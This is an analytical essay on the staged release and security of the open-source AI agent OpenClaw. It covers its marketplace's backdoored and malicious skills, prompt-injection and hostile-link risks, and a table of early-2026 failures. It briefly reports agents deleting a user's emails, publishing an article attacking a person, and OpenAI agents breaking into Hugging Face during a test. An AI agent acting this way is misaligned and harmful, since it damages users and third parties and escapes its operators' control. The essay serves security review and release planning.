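A company can end a user's access by cancelling an invitation only if the user has not downloaded the system. Solaiman considers limits on downloadable systems unreliable even when the developer approves each user, because approved users can pass the files on. Anyone could download OpenClaw from its public repository, and its thousands of forks would have remained if Steinberger had taken the repository down.

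He could have staged the release by first sharing a private copy with fifty people. The copy could have leaked, but this was unlikely because hardly anyone wanted the program yet. Once a project is public, its author can still stage the release of what surrounds the code.

Hosted agents are the easiest to release in stages, because the company running them can admit a hundred customers, watch what goes wrong and then admit more. Staging matters most for services aimed at beginners, such as ai.com, whose founder promised a secure OpenClaw "without any technical skills" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

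A marketplace can widen access to each skill gradually. ClawHub, for example, could show new skills only to volunteers at first. It now requires a publisher's GitHub account to be at least 14 days old, twice the minimum in January. Checks before installation matter a great deal because, as OpenClaw acknowledges, no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges.

Default permissions can also widen in stages. The official version could start by reading mail and drafting replies, then offer to send messages or run commands after a few weeks. In *State of the Claw*, a talk given about five months after OpenClaw was published, Steinberger raised the idea of privileges that grow as trust builds, though he didn't present it as a finished design. The stages would have to be simple. Eykholt and colleagues found OpenClaw's existing permission rules so layered that owners could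 easily weaken their own protection by mistake.

Finally, an official installer can give newcomers a version that has passed its tests and offer the newest one only to people who ask for it. Anyone could still get around this by building the program from source, but few beginners would. Advice alone is much weaker. Steinberger told Fridman that when newcomers on Discord asked what a terminal was, he answered "if you're asking me those questions, you shouldn't use it", but they installed it anyway.

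### Does early release make people safer?

Steinberger was annoyed at first by reports from people who had put the control panel on the public internet against his advice. In the same interview, he called the attention "free security research" that improved the project. He also thought it better that the public had the Moltbook scare in 2026 than in 2030, when AI might be capable enough to justify the scare. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, quotes a similar argument from Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who welcomed hobbyists trying the program first because everyone would learn from them before large companies used it.

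Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thought that the lesson did not justify the risk to users. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, he told anyone who cared about their privacy or their device's security, "don't use OpenClaw. Period." He also warned against typing a password on a friend's computer with OpenClaw installed, so the risk extended to people who had never chosen to take it. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel described the program to Marcus as "AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences". Shea-Blymyer, who shared part of this concern, told Goldman that most average users were unlikely to fully understand the security problems.

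O'Reilly, the researcher who independently found Moltbook's open database, published several of the early warnings about OpenClaw and later became its security adviser. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he calls the program "both a product and an experiment", adds that no setup is perfectly secure, and says he would "by no means" give an agent unrestricted access to his own business.

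The dates support Steinberger's point about how flaws are discovered. The code was public for two months before the week it went viral, but nobody is known to have reported the control-panel flaw until the project became famous. The developers then fixed it within days, and they fixed the later ClawJacked flaw in less than 24 hours. An unknown program could hardly have attracted so many skilled researchers without paying them.

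Protection came much more slowly. In late January, while the project was still called Moltbot, O'Reilly published a skill with a backdoor and artificially raised its popularity to show how easily an attacker could reach owners through ClawHub. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* covered the demonstration, and Krebs (2026) later cited it as evidence that such attacks were easy. The warning came before the ClawHavoc upload on 31 January, but ClawHub added its scanners only after that attack. The control-panel flaw was fixed quickly, but thousands of exposed copies were still vulnerable 11 days later.

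Wide use also failed to reveal some flaws that a systematic review later found. Trail of Bits confirmed 24 in an audit whose results came out in September, after almost eight months of mass attention and well over a thousand reports. Some of those flaws may have been in newer code, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

Early release did teach people about the risks, though slowly and unevenly. In the interview with Fridman, Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, called Moltbook "completely insecure", but asked what the worst outcome could be and said there was "nothing private in there". Wiz had already found email addresses and private conversations in Moltbook's database. If he could misjudge a breach this badly, ordinary owners had little chance of judging one correctly.

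Steinberger also expects better models to help, and stronger models do seem harder to fool. *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, from flyingpenguin, treats this expectation as his main security argument and compares OpenClaw to Telnet, an old remote login tool that sent passwords unencrypted. But Steinberger agreed with Fridman that a more capable model can do more damage when an attack succeeds, so better models alone don't justify skipping review.

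Most of the benefit of early release came from people who knew how to attack software. A few hundred of them could have found the same flaws without several hundred thousand owners connecting their mailboxes. But experts pay no attention to a hobbyist's project until it is famous, and by then ordinary users have arrived too. The first days of rapid growth are therefore the best time to stop adding features, give newcomers a restricted version and ask for help. Steinberger asked for help that week but left the sandbox off.

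### Five failures and what might have caught them

The table matches five failures from early 2026 with the practice most likely to have caught each one. The waits are rough estimates of how long each practice would have delayed the release.

| Failure | Practice that would probably have caught it | Added wait | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-panel link that gave an outsider control (CVE-2026-25253) | outside test of the login system | one to two weeks | about nine weeks after publication |
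| Moltbook's open database | outside test of the website | less than a day | four days after the first post |
| ClawHavoc's malicious skills | limited first access to each new skill | about three days per skill | one day after the mass upload |
| Summer Yue's deleted emails | condition for widening access: pass a test on a very large mailbox | one or two days | 91 days after publication |
| The article attacking Scott Shambaugh | probably none | none | in February, after publication of the article |

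Different people could do the first four checks at the same time, so the whole review might take about two weeks. OpenClaw was public for 59 days before its viral week began, so Steinberger could have had the program reviewed in that time without losing any of his later audience. Moltbook had no such quiet period, but its check was the quickest.

The right test is easier to choose after the failure. A tester in December might have spent the two weeks on prompt injection and never opened a hostile link. The threat model would have helped the tester see which entry points nobody had tried yet.

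The attack on Shambaugh is different because it depended on one operator's instructions and lack of supervision. Releasing the program to a small group first might have made that operator easier to identify, but it was open to everyone. Review is not sufficient, because laboratories with their own review processes still had agents access outside systems in 2026. In July, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

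A single review also goes out of date as the software is updated. Steinberger warned in his talk that a rushed fix can break the product, so fixes need testing too. A small project can't afford a two-week outside review of every release, but it can automatically repeat the large-mailbox and hostile-link tests each time and reserve outside testers for changes to logins, permissions or the sandbox.
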